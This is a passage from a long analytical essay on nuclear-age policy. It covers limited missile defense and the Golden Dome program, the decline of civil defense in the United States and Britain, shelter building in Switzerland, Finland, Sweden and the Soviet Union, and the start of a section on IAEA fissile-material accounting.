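As the Cold War ended, supporters of missile defense turned to smaller threats, such as an accidental launch or an attack by a country with few missiles. In 1991 American officials considered letting both superpowers build limited defenses, and they wanted to know how much a Soviet one would weaken American retaliation. Kent worked through an example in which the Soviet Union had 200 interceptors, each with a 70 percent chance of success, and the United States sent 1,000 warheads against 1,000 targets. The interceptors would stop 140 warheads and save 14 percent of the value of the targets. If the United States replaced 20 warheads with 400 light decoys, the share saved fell to 11 percent. But if Soviet radars could determine where each warhead was heading, the defenders could concentrate on the most valuable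 targets and save 32 percent. Kent concluded that a few hundred interceptors without such radars would do little harm to deterrence.

The collapse of the Soviet Union made that proposal obsolete. In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty so that it could defend itself against terrorists and "rogue states", and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. The United States then placed interceptors in Alaska and California, mainly to stop a small number of missiles from North Korea. American and Russian arsenals continued to shrink for years, which is evidence against the simplest form of the arms-race argument. However, Russia developed weapons designed to evade missile defenses, and President Putin blamed the American withdrawal when he presented them in 2018.

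In January 2025 President Trump ordered a far larger system, now called Golden Dome, to protect the country from missiles of every kind, including those of Russia and China. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system broadly matching the order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Interceptors in space account for more than half of this (DefenseScoop, 2026). The system still could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack, according to the budget office's analysis as quoted in Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026).

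The program's director, General Michael Guetlein, puts the cost at $185 billion through 2035. The two figures may not describe the same system. The Fiscal Times' *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ Could Cost $1.2 Trillion* (2026) reports that the budget office could not estimate the cost of the actual plan because the Pentagon has not settled on an overall design.

The first stage of Guetlein's plan is much smaller than what Trump ordered. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* says the stage is meant to deter a limited attack by a rogue state or a "decapitation" strike, a surprise attack on the country's leaders. It will mostly connect and upgrade weapons the Pentagon already owns. A second stage, due in 2035, would add technology that is not ready yet.

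Funding for both stages is uncertain. Congress had appropriated about $22.9 billion by April 2026. Senate appropriators later cut the fiscal 2027 request from $17.5 billion to $9.4 billion, according to *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations* from the Cato Institute, which opposes the program. *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*, in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon has dropped SpaceX and several other companies from parts of the competition to develop space interceptors. Guetlein says he will not go ahead with those interceptors unless the cost is acceptable. The Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, have questioned whether the country needs the interceptors.

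The best argument for a limited defense is that the attacker may be unable to respond by adding missiles. An accidental launch isn't planned to overwhelm interceptors, and North Korea has far less money for new missiles than Russia or China. A limited defense might also discourage an enemy from firing a few missiles to intimidate the United States, since the enemy would have to fire more to be sure of success, which would increase the risk of full retaliation.

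Lamb and Grego (2026) reply in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* that even small attacks would be hard to stop. A single missile launched by accident could carry five to ten warheads. The crew of one Russian submarine, acting without orders, could launch 16 missiles with about 100 warheads, and North Korea may soon be able to fire 20 missiles with sophisticated countermeasures. The United States has spent more than $500 billion (in 2025 dollars) on missile defense over seven decades, but Lamb and Grego write that no American system has yet been shown to be capable of stopping even one long-range missile or warhead under the conditions of a nuclear attack.

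Space interceptors face the same orbital problem that Kent's analysts found in 1964. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an American Physical Society estimate that stopping one modern solid-fuel missile could take at least 1,600 interceptors. At that rate, even North Korea could probably add missiles more cheaply than the United States could add interceptors. The cost-exchange ratio would still not matter for an accidental launch, but the interceptors would have to work without warning against whatever decoys the missile carried.

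## Why did civil defense fade in the United States and Britain?

In 1964, Pentagon analysts ranked fallout shelters as the best first purchase for saving American lives. But American spending on civil defense was already falling, and in 1968 Britain stood down its civil defense volunteers. Participants and historians have blamed hydrogen bombs and missiles, which made attacks larger and warning times shorter, and a strategy of deterrence that left shelters without a backer. They have also blamed Congress's reluctance to spend money, the division of responsibility between federal, state and local government, public disbelief and moral disgust, and the difficulty of funding something that shows no benefit unless war comes. All of these factors were real, but some came too late to explain the fall in spending.

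### When American spending fell

Yoshpe lists how much presidents requested and how much Congress granted for each fiscal year, and also gives the grants in 1977 dollars. Each fiscal year began in July of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | Share of request granted | Grant in 1977 prices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1951 | 8% | $99 million |
| 1953 | 7% | $129 million |
| 1957 | 76% | $243 million |
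| 1958 | 30% | $101 million |
| 1962 | All of the Berlin supplement | $580 million |
| 1964 | 32% | $241 million |
| 1969 | 78% | $111 million |
| 1972 | 100% | $112 million |
| 1980 | 92% | $80 million |

Congress was reluctant to fund civil defense from the start. It granted about a tenth of what President Truman requested for fiscal 1951 to 1953, before the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen bomb or a missile that could reach America. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fear of Fallout* (2014) puts some of the blame on Millard Caldwell, the first civil defense administrator, who spoke carelessly of shelters for every person in the country. Caldwell told senators in 1951 that they should support civil defense if it was a necessity and abandon it if it was not, but for the next three decades Congress mostly did neither.

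American civil defense spending rose in the early years of the hydrogen bomb, from $142 million in fiscal 1954 to $243 million in fiscal 1957 (in 1977 prices), while Americans were learning about fallout. It then fell by more than half in fiscal 1958, which began a month before the first Soviet test of an intercontinental missile. The new weapons damaged the program's credibility more than its budget, because they made one plan after another obsolete.

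Secrecy and divided responsibility made this worse. Federal law gave states and cities primary responsibility for civil defense, but officials in Washington could not tell them how far fallout might spread. By mid-1954 the federal agency was changing its plans to allow for fallout, but the government did not release the details until February 1955, nearly a year after the Bravo test. States also had to pay their own civil defense staff. The division of responsibility helps explain why local programs were weak, but it had been in the law since 1950, so it cannot explain why federal spending rose and fell.

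After 1962, Congress first refused to fund civil defense at the level presidents requested, and then presidents requested much less. More than two-thirds of the money Kennedy requested for fiscal 1963 depended on a shelter bill that a Senate subcommittee later shelved, and President Johnson did not press for the bill. Requests then fell by more than three-quarters between fiscal 1965 and fiscal 1969. In fiscal 1972 Congress granted everything President Nixon requested, so congressional refusals do not explain why the program was small that year.

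McNamara's doctrine of assured destruction and calmer relations with Moscow probably helped keep the US civil defense program small, but they did not start its decline. The doctrine took shape in 1964 and 1965, when spending had already fallen by more than half from its peak. *Nuclear Fallout Shelters Were Never Going to Work* (Klara, 2017) dates the start of the decline to the Moscow hotline and the nonproliferation treaty, which followed the Cuban missile crisis. But Washington and Moscow agreed on the hotline in June 1963, at the end of a fiscal year in which spending had halved, and the treaty came five years later.

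### Eisenhower's advisers debate shelters

A general preference for deterrence had counted against shelters well before McNamara. The National Security Council discussed the Gaither committee's shelter proposal on January 16, 1958. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council*, civil defense director Leo Hoegh argued that $22.5 billion of fallout shelters might save 50 million people. He compared the cost, about $125 a person, to a year's car insurance. He also thought shelters would strengthen deterrence, because the Soviet Union would see that the United States could survive a war and was therefore ready to retaliate.

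Secretary of State John Foster Dulles replied that a country could hardly maintain an offensive and a defensive mood at the same time. He expected a large shelter program to weaken Americans' faith in retaliation and alarm allies who could not afford one. Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy pointed out that most of the taxes would come from the cities, which fallout shelters would not protect from a direct attack. His hometown had recently voted down a bond issue for a modest civil defense program. Vice President Nixon thought that sending a program to Congress that year would produce "an unmitigated mess." He also doubted that the difference between 40 million and 60 million deaths would matter much, because 40 million would finish the United States. Eisenhower saw no use in talking about recovery after 100 million casualties, though he conceded that shelters might help if air defenses first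 reduced the damage to a manageable level.

The council decided against a nationwide program and put "predominant emphasis" on retaliatory forces and active defenses. Eisenhower's wish for a balanced budget was only part of the reason. Budget officials projected a $19 billion deficit over five years with shelters and a surplus without them, but Eisenhower's chief economic adviser said the economy could bear the cost. In its formal decision, which was top secret and so not written for the public, the council called cost "only one, but not the determining, element". According to the National Park Service, Eisenhower also worried that a federal shelter system might eventually lead to a "garrison state" in which civilians lost their liberties.

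In March the council approved research and a limited number of prototype shelters, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on these meetings. The Treasury had objected to building prototypes all over the country. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 360th NSC Meeting* records the Treasury's fear that the prototypes would cause a reaction from the public and Congress that would end in a huge federal program. So at least some officials worried that the public would want too many shelters.

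### The private shelter boom of 1961

For a few months in 1961, the public seemed to want fallout shelters. About 1,500 homes had them when Kennedy took office, according to American Heritage's *When Bunkers Last In The Backyard Bloom'd*. After his July speech on Berlin, officials distributed 22 million copies of a booklet on family shelters. The number of government-approved shelter manufacturers rose from 40 to 120 in two months, and hundreds more had no approval. A prefabricated shelter cost around $2,000.

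Many homeowners ran into practical problems with shelters. In Elk Grove Village, Illinois, the crawl spaces under the houses were too low for a two-week stay and the water table was too high to dig deeper, so nobody built a shelter in the first three months. One civil defense official inspected 30 home shelters and found that 27 did not meet the minimum standard. Willard Libby, a Nobel laureate and prominent advocate of shelters, announced that he had built one for $30, but a brush fire then partly destroyed it.

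Shelter owners also had to decide what to do about neighbors who had none. A Texas hardware dealer told reporters he had four rifles and a tear-gas gun to keep his neighbors out. In late September a Jesuit priest, L. C. McHugh, wrote that Christians could use violence to defend a full shelter. Angus Dun, the Episcopal bishop of Washington, called that "utterly immoral", and many other clergy agreed. Customers began asking contractors to work in secret, and one manufacturer advertised unmarked trucks. In November scientists warned that firestorms could turn suburban shelters into ovens. By May 1962 one manufacturer estimated that about 600 shelter firms had gone out of business.

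American Heritage's own account suggests that there was little shelter building for the moral outcry to stop, though the magazine credits the outcry with ending the boom. In early October, before Dun spoke, for every homeowner who had decided to build, at least a hundred had done nothing. By November, only 19 people in Cook County, Illinois (population 3.5 million), had applied for a permit. Such figures miss people who built in secret. One estimate reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the national total at 200,000 shelters by 1965, or one for every 266 households. Even without the clergy's objections, expense, shoddy construction and fatalism would probably have kept the number low, and the Berlin crisis was easing.

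The controversy did embarrass Kennedy, who told his aide Arthur Schlesinger that he wished he had never made the remarks that stirred it up. Public shelters avoided most of the moral problem, since no family would have to guard its door. Congress still cut funding for public shelters, so disgust with private ones cannot be the main reason for the decline.

Public shelters had their own drawbacks. Klara reports that two-thirds of them were near likely targets. In 1963 a Harlem woman told the *New York Times* that the rats in her assigned cellar were "as big as dogs", and that she would run if fallout came. Even so, the opinion surveys Yoshpe summarizes found that a large majority of Americans favored an adequate civil defense program, and that people thought the government was doing more than it was. The few opponents were unusually influential and vocal. Most of the public would have accepted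 a larger program but did not demand one, and members of Congress could vote against shelters with little political risk.

### Cities that refused crisis relocation

Local governments resisted more openly in the early 1980s. FEMA wanted crisis relocation plans for more than 3,000 areas but had approved fewer than 400 by November 1982, according to Facing South's *Duck and Cover* (1982). Led by Cambridge, Massachusetts, places including New York, San Francisco, Sacramento, Houston, and Greensboro, North Carolina, rejected the plans as deceptive and unworkable.

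The Cambridge council concluded that only nuclear disarmament could protect its residents, and mailed a booklet on nuclear weapons to 30,000 homes. In The Harvard Crimson's *The Civil Defense Solution*, a FEMA official plays down the revolt by saying that only 11 of 3,000 cities dissented. That comparison is misleading because the places that refused included some of the largest cities in the country. Many civil defense professionals still supported relocation. The Texas Observer (1980) found that most officials in Texas did, arguing that frightened people would flee anyway and would fare worse without a plan.

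Federal spending had been below $120 million a year in 1977 prices for more than a decade before the refusals, so they did not cause the decline. They did obstruct the Reagan administration's attempt to reverse it, as did the administration's own spokesmen. In 1982 T. K. Jones, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that everybody would make it "if there are enough shovels to go around", meaning shovels to dig holes and cover them with doors and three feet of dirt.

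### Britain and Protect and Survive

Civil defense also declined in Britain, which had no separately elected president and Congress and no state governments. The Civil Defence Corps peaked at 330,000 volunteers in 1954. PoliticsHome attributes the later retreat to the hydrogen bomb and a weak economy. In 1957 the government disbanded the Home Guard, which it had revived to fight Soviet paratroopers. That year's defense white paper stressed the destructive power of hydrogen bombs and conceded that Britain could not adequately protect its people from them. It did not clearly explain why the country should keep any civil defense.

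The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), founded the following year, made good use of this. British Online Archives' *A Battleground of Facts* describes CND's central claim as being that even the government admitted civil defense was pointless. The Institute of Historical Research's *Civil defence a nuclear smokescreen* (2010) introduces a history by Matthew Grant, who says both the campaigners and the economy contributed to the abandonment of civil defense in 1968. The economy looks more important, because the retreat began before CND existed and the government stood down the Corps in a package of spending cuts in January 1968, two months after it devalued the pound.

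Officials continued to prepare advice for the public. Between 1974 and 1976 they produced *Protect and Survive*, a booklet and set of films for release only if war seemed near. According to the London Review of Books' *No Place for Grumblers*, the government published the booklet in 1980 because someone had leaked the films to the BBC. The booklet told families to lean doors against an inside wall, cover them with bags of earth, and shelter underneath. This advice could have helped people far from the explosions, but readers in peacetime found it grotesque.

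Subterranea Britannica's *Civil Defence in the 1980s* calls the general condemnation of the booklet largely uninformed. CND revived, and many Labour councils declared themselves nuclear-free zones and refused to take part in exercises. *Hard Rock*, which was to have been the biggest exercise since the 1960s, was cancelled in 1982, and *Protest and survive* (2018) links the cancellation to the campaigners' influence. *How to survive a nuclear war* (2013) reports that, in opinion polls collected by the government's Central Office of Information in 1985, 40 percent of Britons expected a nuclear war in their lifetime and 80 percent did not expect to survive one. Yet this public disbelief was strongest long after the main cuts, during a modest revival in which local authorities were receiving more money for civil defense.

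### Herman Kahn and the case for shelters

Much of this fatalism rested on the idea that above some level of destruction, the number of dead no longer matters. Herman Kahn, a physicist and strategist at RAND, attacked that idea in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). His table of "tragic but distinguishable" outcomes ran from two million dead and one year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and a century of recovery. He thought recovery might take ten years with 20 million dead and twenty years with 40 million. He also denied that the survivors would envy the dead, and expected most survivors to lead reasonably normal lives if the country had prepared.

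Kahn's argument implies that the 20 million lives between Nixon's figures of 40 and 60 million deaths are worth saving, even in a catastrophe. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, had made a similar point at the 1958 meeting. He agreed that deterrence should come first, but said that it might fail and that survivors would then find it demoralizing that the government had done nothing to shelter them.

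Even the neglected American program may have been worth its cost. In 1979 its director, Bardyl Tirana, estimated that a large nuclear exchange would kill about 140 million Americans. He thought that three decades of civil defense might have added six to eight million survivors, mainly by teaching people about fallout. The grants that Yoshpe lists total about $4.7 billion in 1977 prices. If such a war had happened, that would have been less than $800 for each additional survivor.

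Kahn was right that the difference between terrible outcomes matters, but his estimates of recovery time were much less certain. They depended on survivors having enough food, fuel and working industry to rebuild, and on the war ending soon enough for them to start. Eisenhower did not expect those conditions to hold. He told the council that after casualties on the scale it was discussing, civilization could not be rebuilt even in two centuries. The two men disagreed mainly about what a war would leave behind, and no one could test either view. Critics also worried that preparing to survive a war might make one more likely.

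### Floods, fires and storms

Civil defense agencies took on natural disasters, which happened every year. The federal government gave its civil defense agency responsibility for them in 1953, and 39 states allowed their civil defense programs to respond to them by 1955, according to *The Lessons of Civil Defense Federalism for the Homeland Security Era* (Roberts, 2014). When the Bel-Air fire destroyed hundreds of homes in Los Angeles, the city ran its response from civil defense command posts. In 1965, Hurricane Betsy drove 30,000 of the 40,000 residents of St. Bernard Parish, next to New Orleans, from their homes, and the local civil defense agency sheltered them in schools and gyms.

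Some civil defense agencies performed badly in storms. Portland, Oregon, abolished its agency in 1963 because the agency's warnings and communications had fallen short during a storm that killed 40 people the previous October. But the city's fire and police departments took over the agency's underground command center and evacuation planning. After Hurricane Betsy, which killed at least 75 people, the physicist Edward Teller said that a faster evacuation would have saved lives in New Orleans, but city officials disagreed.

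Roberts counts the turn to natural disasters as a success of the civil defense era. The federal government provided a national purpose, plans and training, and left states and cities free to adapt them to the dangers they faced. He contrasts this with homeland security programs after 2001, in which federal officials gave detailed instructions and criticized local offices that used the money for other purposes. His evidence shows more clearly that the civil defense agencies lasted than that they saved many lives. He also concedes that they would not have been an effective defense against a nuclear attack, which was the purpose Congress had created them for.

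FEMA made the merger of civil defense and disaster relief official in 1979. In Britain, a 1986 law let councils use civil defense resources in peacetime emergencies. American emergency managers replaced their old "CD" badge with an "EM" badge in 2006. Britain has recently turned back toward preparing for war, and The Week's *Civil defence* reports that the Cabinet Office has set up a Home Defence Programme.

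### Which explanations fit the evidence

The best-supported explanation is that hydrogen bombs made it far more expensive to protect people in cities, combined with governments' preference for spending on weapons that might prevent a war. Both causes were at work in London by 1957 and in Washington by January 1958, before McNamara's doctrine, the quarrel over private shelters and the protests of the 1980s. Congress had already kept the U.S. program small, and later blocked Kennedy's attempt to expand it.

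Civil defense also lost support because its benefit was hard to see. American spending jumped during the Korean War and the Berlin crisis, and fell when the danger seemed to pass. This is only part of the explanation, since the benefit of nuclear missiles was also hard to see and Congress kept paying for them. Missiles had the support of the armed services and were supposed to prevent war, while civil defense was run by a weak agency that presidents kept reorganizing and was meant only to make a war less deadly if deterrence failed.

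Britain had less money than the United States and most of its people lived near likely targets, so it had good reason to think it could not afford effective protection. The United States had less excuse, because the full fallout shelter program that McNamara's analysts studied would have cost roughly a tenth of one year's military budget.

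## Why did some countries keep their shelters?

Switzerland, Finland and Sweden faced the same hydrogen bombs as Britain and the United States, but kept building shelters long after those two had given up. If the bombs had made protection hopeless, or if no public would pay for it in peacetime, these three should have stopped too. The comparison is imperfect because they were small countries outside both Cold War alliances, but it does distinguish between some explanations that fit the American and British record equally well.

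### Who has to build

In May 1959 Swiss voters approved a civil protection clause in the constitution with 62.3 percent in favor, according to Newly Swissed. A saying at the time was that neutrality would not protect the Swiss from radioactivity. From 1963 the law required new buildings to include a shelter, with the aim of providing a place for every inhabitant. The Federal Office for Civil Protection (BABS) now counts around 370,000 shelters. The Swiss Times' *Babs Informs with New Brochure About Safe Spaces* puts their capacity at about nine million people, roughly the whole population, though some city centers and outlying areas have too few places.

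The usual Swiss shelter is a cellar room in a block of flats. BABS's *Shelters for the population* describes a reinforced concrete shell, a blast door, an emergency exit in case the building collapses, and a ventilation system with a filter against radioactive, biological and chemical contamination. In peacetime, people use these rooms for storage, as playrooms or as club premises. They may not alter the shell or the ventilation, and they must be able to clear the room and set up beds and dry toilets within five days. Inspectors check the shelters at least every ten years.

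Finland requires a shelter in buildings where people live or work if the floor area is at least 1,200 square meters, according to the City of Kerava's *Self preparedness*. Anyone whose building has no shelter is expected to take cover at home. Private owners run 85 percent of the shelters, and many serve as sports centers, shopping malls or parking garages, according to Archinect's *As the threat of war mounts, Finland's high-tech bomb shelter system*.

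Swedish law also makes developers build shelters, but only when a state agency orders it. Under the shelter act in force since June 1, 2026 (Svensk författningssamling, *Lag om skyddsrum och skyddade utrymmen*, 2026), the agency decides case by case whether a new building needs a shelter, as far as state funds allow.

| | Switzerland | Finland | Sweden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must build | Owners of new homes where places are short, mostly larger buildings; others pay a fee | Owners of new buildings above the size threshold | Developers whom the state orders to build |
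| Places | About 9 million | 4.8 million | About 7 million |
| Places as a share of population | About 100% | About 85% | About two-thirds |
| Who pays for construction | The owner | The owner | The state repays reasonable extra costs |
| Time allowed to make a shelter ready | 5 days | 72 hours | 48 hours |

### Why a building code outlasts a budget

A shelter costs much less when the builder is already digging a cellar. For the Swiss defense ministry's report on its new shelter rules, *Änderung der Zivilschutzverordnung (Schutzbauten)* (VBS, 2025), independent engineers calculated that a shelter place costs on average 1,400 francs more than the same space in an ordinary cellar. At that price, nine million places would cost 12.6 billion francs. Few parliaments would approve that sum at once, but spread over sixty years it comes to about 210 million francs a year, or 23 francs for each of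 today's inhabitants. Most of them would have paid it as part of the price or rent of a new flat, without noticing.

The program cost much more at its height. Swissinfo cites an official statement that Switzerland was spending half a billion francs a year on shelters in 1984, when the government still subsidized them. That was nearly 80 francs per person, or about $33 at the 1984 exchange rate. The American civil defense grant for fiscal 1980 was about 36 cents per person in 1977 prices.

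The larger advantage of a building code is political. An annual program needs a majority every year, even when war seems unlikely, while a code stays in force until a majority repeals it. Swissinfo quotes the Swiss civil protection office (BABS) as admitting that "in peacetime, spending on war scenarios is not very popular". *Dachstrategie Schutzbauten* (2025), the office's overall shelter strategy, says the Swiss long thought an armed conflict unlikely. Builders kept building shelters anyway, although a 2011 revision of the law limited the requirement to larger buildings.

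Sweden's duty to build shelters depended on the state budget. The state repaid the extra cost, so it could save money by ordering no more shelters, and around 2002 it stopped. An international comparison by Swissinfo listed 7.2 million shelter places in Sweden in 2006 and 3.4 million in Finland. Sweden has about the same number today, although its population has grown, while Finland, where owners pay, reports 4.8 million. The two Finnish counts may not use the same method. Sweden was also dismantling the rest of its civil defense in those years, so the method of payment was probably not the only cause.

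There is a similar contrast within Switzerland between public shelters, which are funded by fees, and installations for civil defense staff, such as command posts, which depend on the federal budget. Owners who do not build a shelter pay a fee for each missing place, and at the end of 2022 the cantons held about 880 million francs from these fees for public shelters and repairs. About two hundred of the staff installations are at least forty years old. Renewing them would cost 220 million francs, but the government has only about 9 million a year for the work, so it would take 24 years. The government planned to raise this to 14 or 15 million a year from 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to modernise shelters amid global conflicts*.

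A building code does nothing for people in older buildings, so protection spreads only as fast as new construction. It also creates repair costs decades later. The Swiss now want to replace ventilation units and filters after forty years, and many cantons doubt that the fees will cover the work. The defense ministry answers that the cantons had long known the replacements were coming, and that many of them charged less than the law allowed or spent part of the money on other things.

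The United States could not easily have copied Switzerland's shelter requirement, because states and cities write American building codes. Kennedy had to offer subsidies instead, and Congress had to approve them. Britain's Parliament could have imposed a similar requirement but chose not to.

### Neutrality, likely targets and public trust

None of the three countries had nuclear weapons or an ally pledged to use them on its behalf. Eisenhower's advisers could argue that money for shelters was better spent on retaliation, but Swiss and Finnish ministers could not. This probably helped keep the shelter programs going, but neutrality alone does not explain why they lasted. Austria was also neutral and built far fewer shelters, while Norway belonged to NATO and still required them in large new buildings until 1998. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, and both have kept their shelters.

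The kind of attack a country expects matters more. Switzerland was an unlikely target for hundreds of warheads, but a war between its neighbors could have covered it in fallout. Thick concrete gives a high protection factor against fallout, and the Pentagon's 1964 figures showed that fallout protection was the cheap part of civil defense. BABS claims a high chance of survival in most situations, including near misses, but only partial protection from direct hits by larger conventional weapons. Sweden's government concluded in the mid-1990s that the main danger was a fast conventional war with little warning. According to Regeringen's *Ett starkare skydd för civilbefolkningen vid höjd beredskap* (2026), the proposal that led to the new act, the government at that time preferred to protect people where they lived and worked, because evacuation would take too long and the country needed them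 at their jobs. Shelters are a sensible response to that kind of war, but they would have been a poor response to the attack Manhattan faced in 1970.

Conscription seems to be a less important cause. It gives Switzerland people to run its civil defense, although Swissinfo's *Switzerland to raise maximum civil defence age to 40* reports that the service is still short of staff. The United States also drafted young men until 1973, but its shelter program had been shrinking for a decade by then.

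The role of public trust is harder to judge. The Swiss vote of 1959 is good evidence that people wanted protection at the start. But Finland still had its shelters in the 1980s, when the public was largely indifferent to civil defense. Inspections in 1986 found faults in two-thirds of the shelters in private buildings. Trust may be necessary to pass a law requiring shelters, and it would matter a great deal in an emergency, but the Finnish case suggests that such a law can keep working for decades without much public enthusiasm.

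### What the Soviet Union really had

The Soviet Union is a harder test because it faced thousands of American warheads. In the 1970s a group of Western analysts argued that it was preparing to survive a nuclear war and might therefore be more willing to risk one. The group included T. K. Jones, who later made the remark about shovels. In 1976 Paul Nitze cited a Soviet manual's estimate that evacuation and shelters would limit losses to 3 or 4 percent of the population. By then the Soviet government's stated goal was to be able to shelter everyone.

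The CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1978), an unclassified summary of a much longer study, found a real program that fell well short of this. More than 100,000 people worked in it full time. About 110,000 leaders and officials probably had places in hardened command posts. For everyone else there were at least 15,000 blast shelters, which could hold 10 to 20 million people, depending on whether each person got one square meter or half of one. That was 10 to 20 percent of the population of the larger cities. The CIA expected further analysis to raise the figure, which excluded subways. Moscow's subways might have held another 17 to 34 percent of the city's population.

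Most city dwellers would have had to evacuate, which the CIA thought would take two or three days on average and up to a week in the largest cities. It found no evidence that any large city had practiced evacuating. Industry was no better protected than before, because ministries kept building new plants next to old ones. Many citizens did not take the program seriously, and factory managers were reluctant to spare workers for it.

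The agency then simulated an American retaliatory attack on military and economic targets. With a few hours' warning, the Soviet Union would suffer well over 100 million casualties, more than half of them deaths. Two or three days of evacuation would cut the total by more than half. With a week or more, casualties might fall to the "low tens of millions", about half of them deaths. If that means 10 to 15 million dead, the toll would be 4 to 6 percent of the Soviet population at the time, close to the manual's claim. The alarmed analysts were therefore right about what the program might achieve at its best. But that result required the United States to leave its forces on ordinary alert for a week while it watched the cities empty, and then to launch an attack that was not aimed at people. The CIA concluded that Soviet leaders could not have confidence in such a result, and that civil defense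 would not embolden them to run a higher risk of nuclear attack.

Estimates of the cost of Soviet civil defense added to the alarm. Duplicating just its pay, special units and shelter construction in the United States would have cost about $2 billion in 1976, when Congress was granting less than $100 million a year for civil defense. But about 70 percent of that estimate was manpower priced at American wages. In rubles, the same items took less than 1 percent of Soviet defense spending.

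The Soviet program is evidence against the idea that hydrogen bombs made governments abandon civil defense. A government that faced no elections and had the military in charge could keep the program going despite public apathy. The program is also evidence that the bombs made blast protection very expensive, because after decades of building, the shelters could hold at most about a fifth of the people in the larger cities.

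### The European revival since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine led European governments to reassess their shelters, and they are planning mainly for the kind of war they see there. BABS's strategy names cruise missiles, ballistic missiles, drones and long-range artillery as the chief danger to Swiss civilians, and says BABS can no longer entirely rule out the use of nuclear weapons. The old system relies on people being at home when the alarm sounds. But in much of Ukraine, daily life continues between attacks, and 29 percent of Swiss residents commute to another municipality. BABS therefore wants simple refuges near workplaces, without filters against radioactive or chemical contamination.

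Swiss ministers approved new shelter rules on October 22, 2025, which took effect on January 1, 2026 (BABS, *Faktenblatt Umsetzung Konzept Schutzbauten*, 2025). The fee for each missing shelter place is now 1,400 francs, up from between 400 and 800. The homeowners' association had asked for no more than 930. Extensions and conversions that create new living space or hospital beds now count as new buildings, and cantons can require shelters in smaller apartment buildings where there are too few places. Public shelters that have never had beds and toilets are to get them.

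Finland has had less to change. Its Interior Ministry reviewed 245 inspection records and found only a few shelters that owners could not make ready within the legal limit of 72 hours (republished by IEU Monitoring, February 2025). One obstacle was a faulty sewer valve. Suomi.fi's official guide *Preparedness in housing companies* (2026) tells residents that they will have to prepare the shelter themselves, starting by emptying their storage cages. In September 2026 more than 2,000 people rehearsed in Kuopio for missile strikes and cyberattacks on power and water.

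Sweden has so far announced much more than it has built. The new act requires owners to make room for others when the government declares a heightened state of alert, and serious violations carry up to four years in prison. The civil defense minister says in Fastighetstidningen, a property magazine, that the changes will make another 1.5 million places available. These are mostly in existing basements, road tunnels and subway stations, which give less protection than a proper shelter. Myndigheten för civilt försvar's *Så går arbetet med upprustningen av landets skyddsrum* (2026), a progress report from the civil defense agency, gives this year's shelter budget as about 200 million kronor. Sweden has about 64,000 shelters, according to bb.lv's *Preparing for War, the Swedish Civil Contingencies Agency Changed Its Name* (2026), so the budget is roughly 3,100 kronor per shelter. The agency plans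 2,000 full inspections in 2026. At that rate, inspecting every shelter would take 32 years, though the agency gave 41,000 at least a lighter check between 2015 and 2025. It finished modernizing six of the country's 166 largest shelters in 2025 and had more than 30 such projects under way.

Countries that had neglected their shelters now have more to rebuild. Norway's government proposed in January 2025 to bring back the shelter requirement it had dropped in 1998, for new buildings above 1,000 square meters. A Polish law in force since the same month reserves at least 0.3 percent of national income a year for civil protection, and from 2026 it requires developers to design the underground levels of many new buildings so that people can shelter there. Germany had fewer than 600 public shelters left, with room for about half a million of its 84 million people. In June 2025 the head of its civil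 protection office called for a million places as quickly as possible in tunnels, subway stations, garages and basements, because new bunkers would take too long and cost too much. The European Union's preparedness strategy of March 2025 covers floods, pandemics and cyberattacks as well as war, and its best-known advice is for every household to keep 72 hours of supplies.

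## How does control of fissile material stop a bomb?

Nobody can build a nuclear explosive of any type without fissile material, as Friess, Kütt and colleagues note in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*. A shelter program has to cover a whole country, because nobody knows where a bomb will fall, but controls on fissile material apply only to the plants, reactors and stores that hold highly enriched uranium or plutonium.

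### Why material is a bigger obstacle than knowledge

The American government published a general account of the bomb's physics within a week of Hiroshima. In the 1960s the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory considered credible, but they had no fissile material to build it with.

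Making fissile material was the expensive part of building a bomb from the beginning. More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went to the uranium and plutonium plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and about 4 percent went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. A state can do design work in a few offices, but much of the equipment for an enrichment or reprocessing plant comes from a small number of suppliers.

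### Counting plutonium

The IAEA's unit of measurement is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also sets goals for how soon its inspectors should detect that this much material is missing.

| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting a loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
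| Highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The deadlines are shorter for material that is closer to use in a weapon. They do not guarantee a warning in time because, by the IAEA's estimate, a state with everything else ready could turn some forms of separated material into bomb components in less than a month.

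Inspectors check a plant much as an auditor checks a warehouse. They take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with the measured closing stock. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". Suppose a large reprocessing plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. Its books show 600 kg, but its staff measure only 560 kg. The 40 kg difference equals five significant quantities.

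Measurement errors at such plants have typically been around 1 percent of the plutonium passing through, which here is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A shortfall of 40 kg or more would therefore appear in about three years out of ten even if nobody had taken anything.

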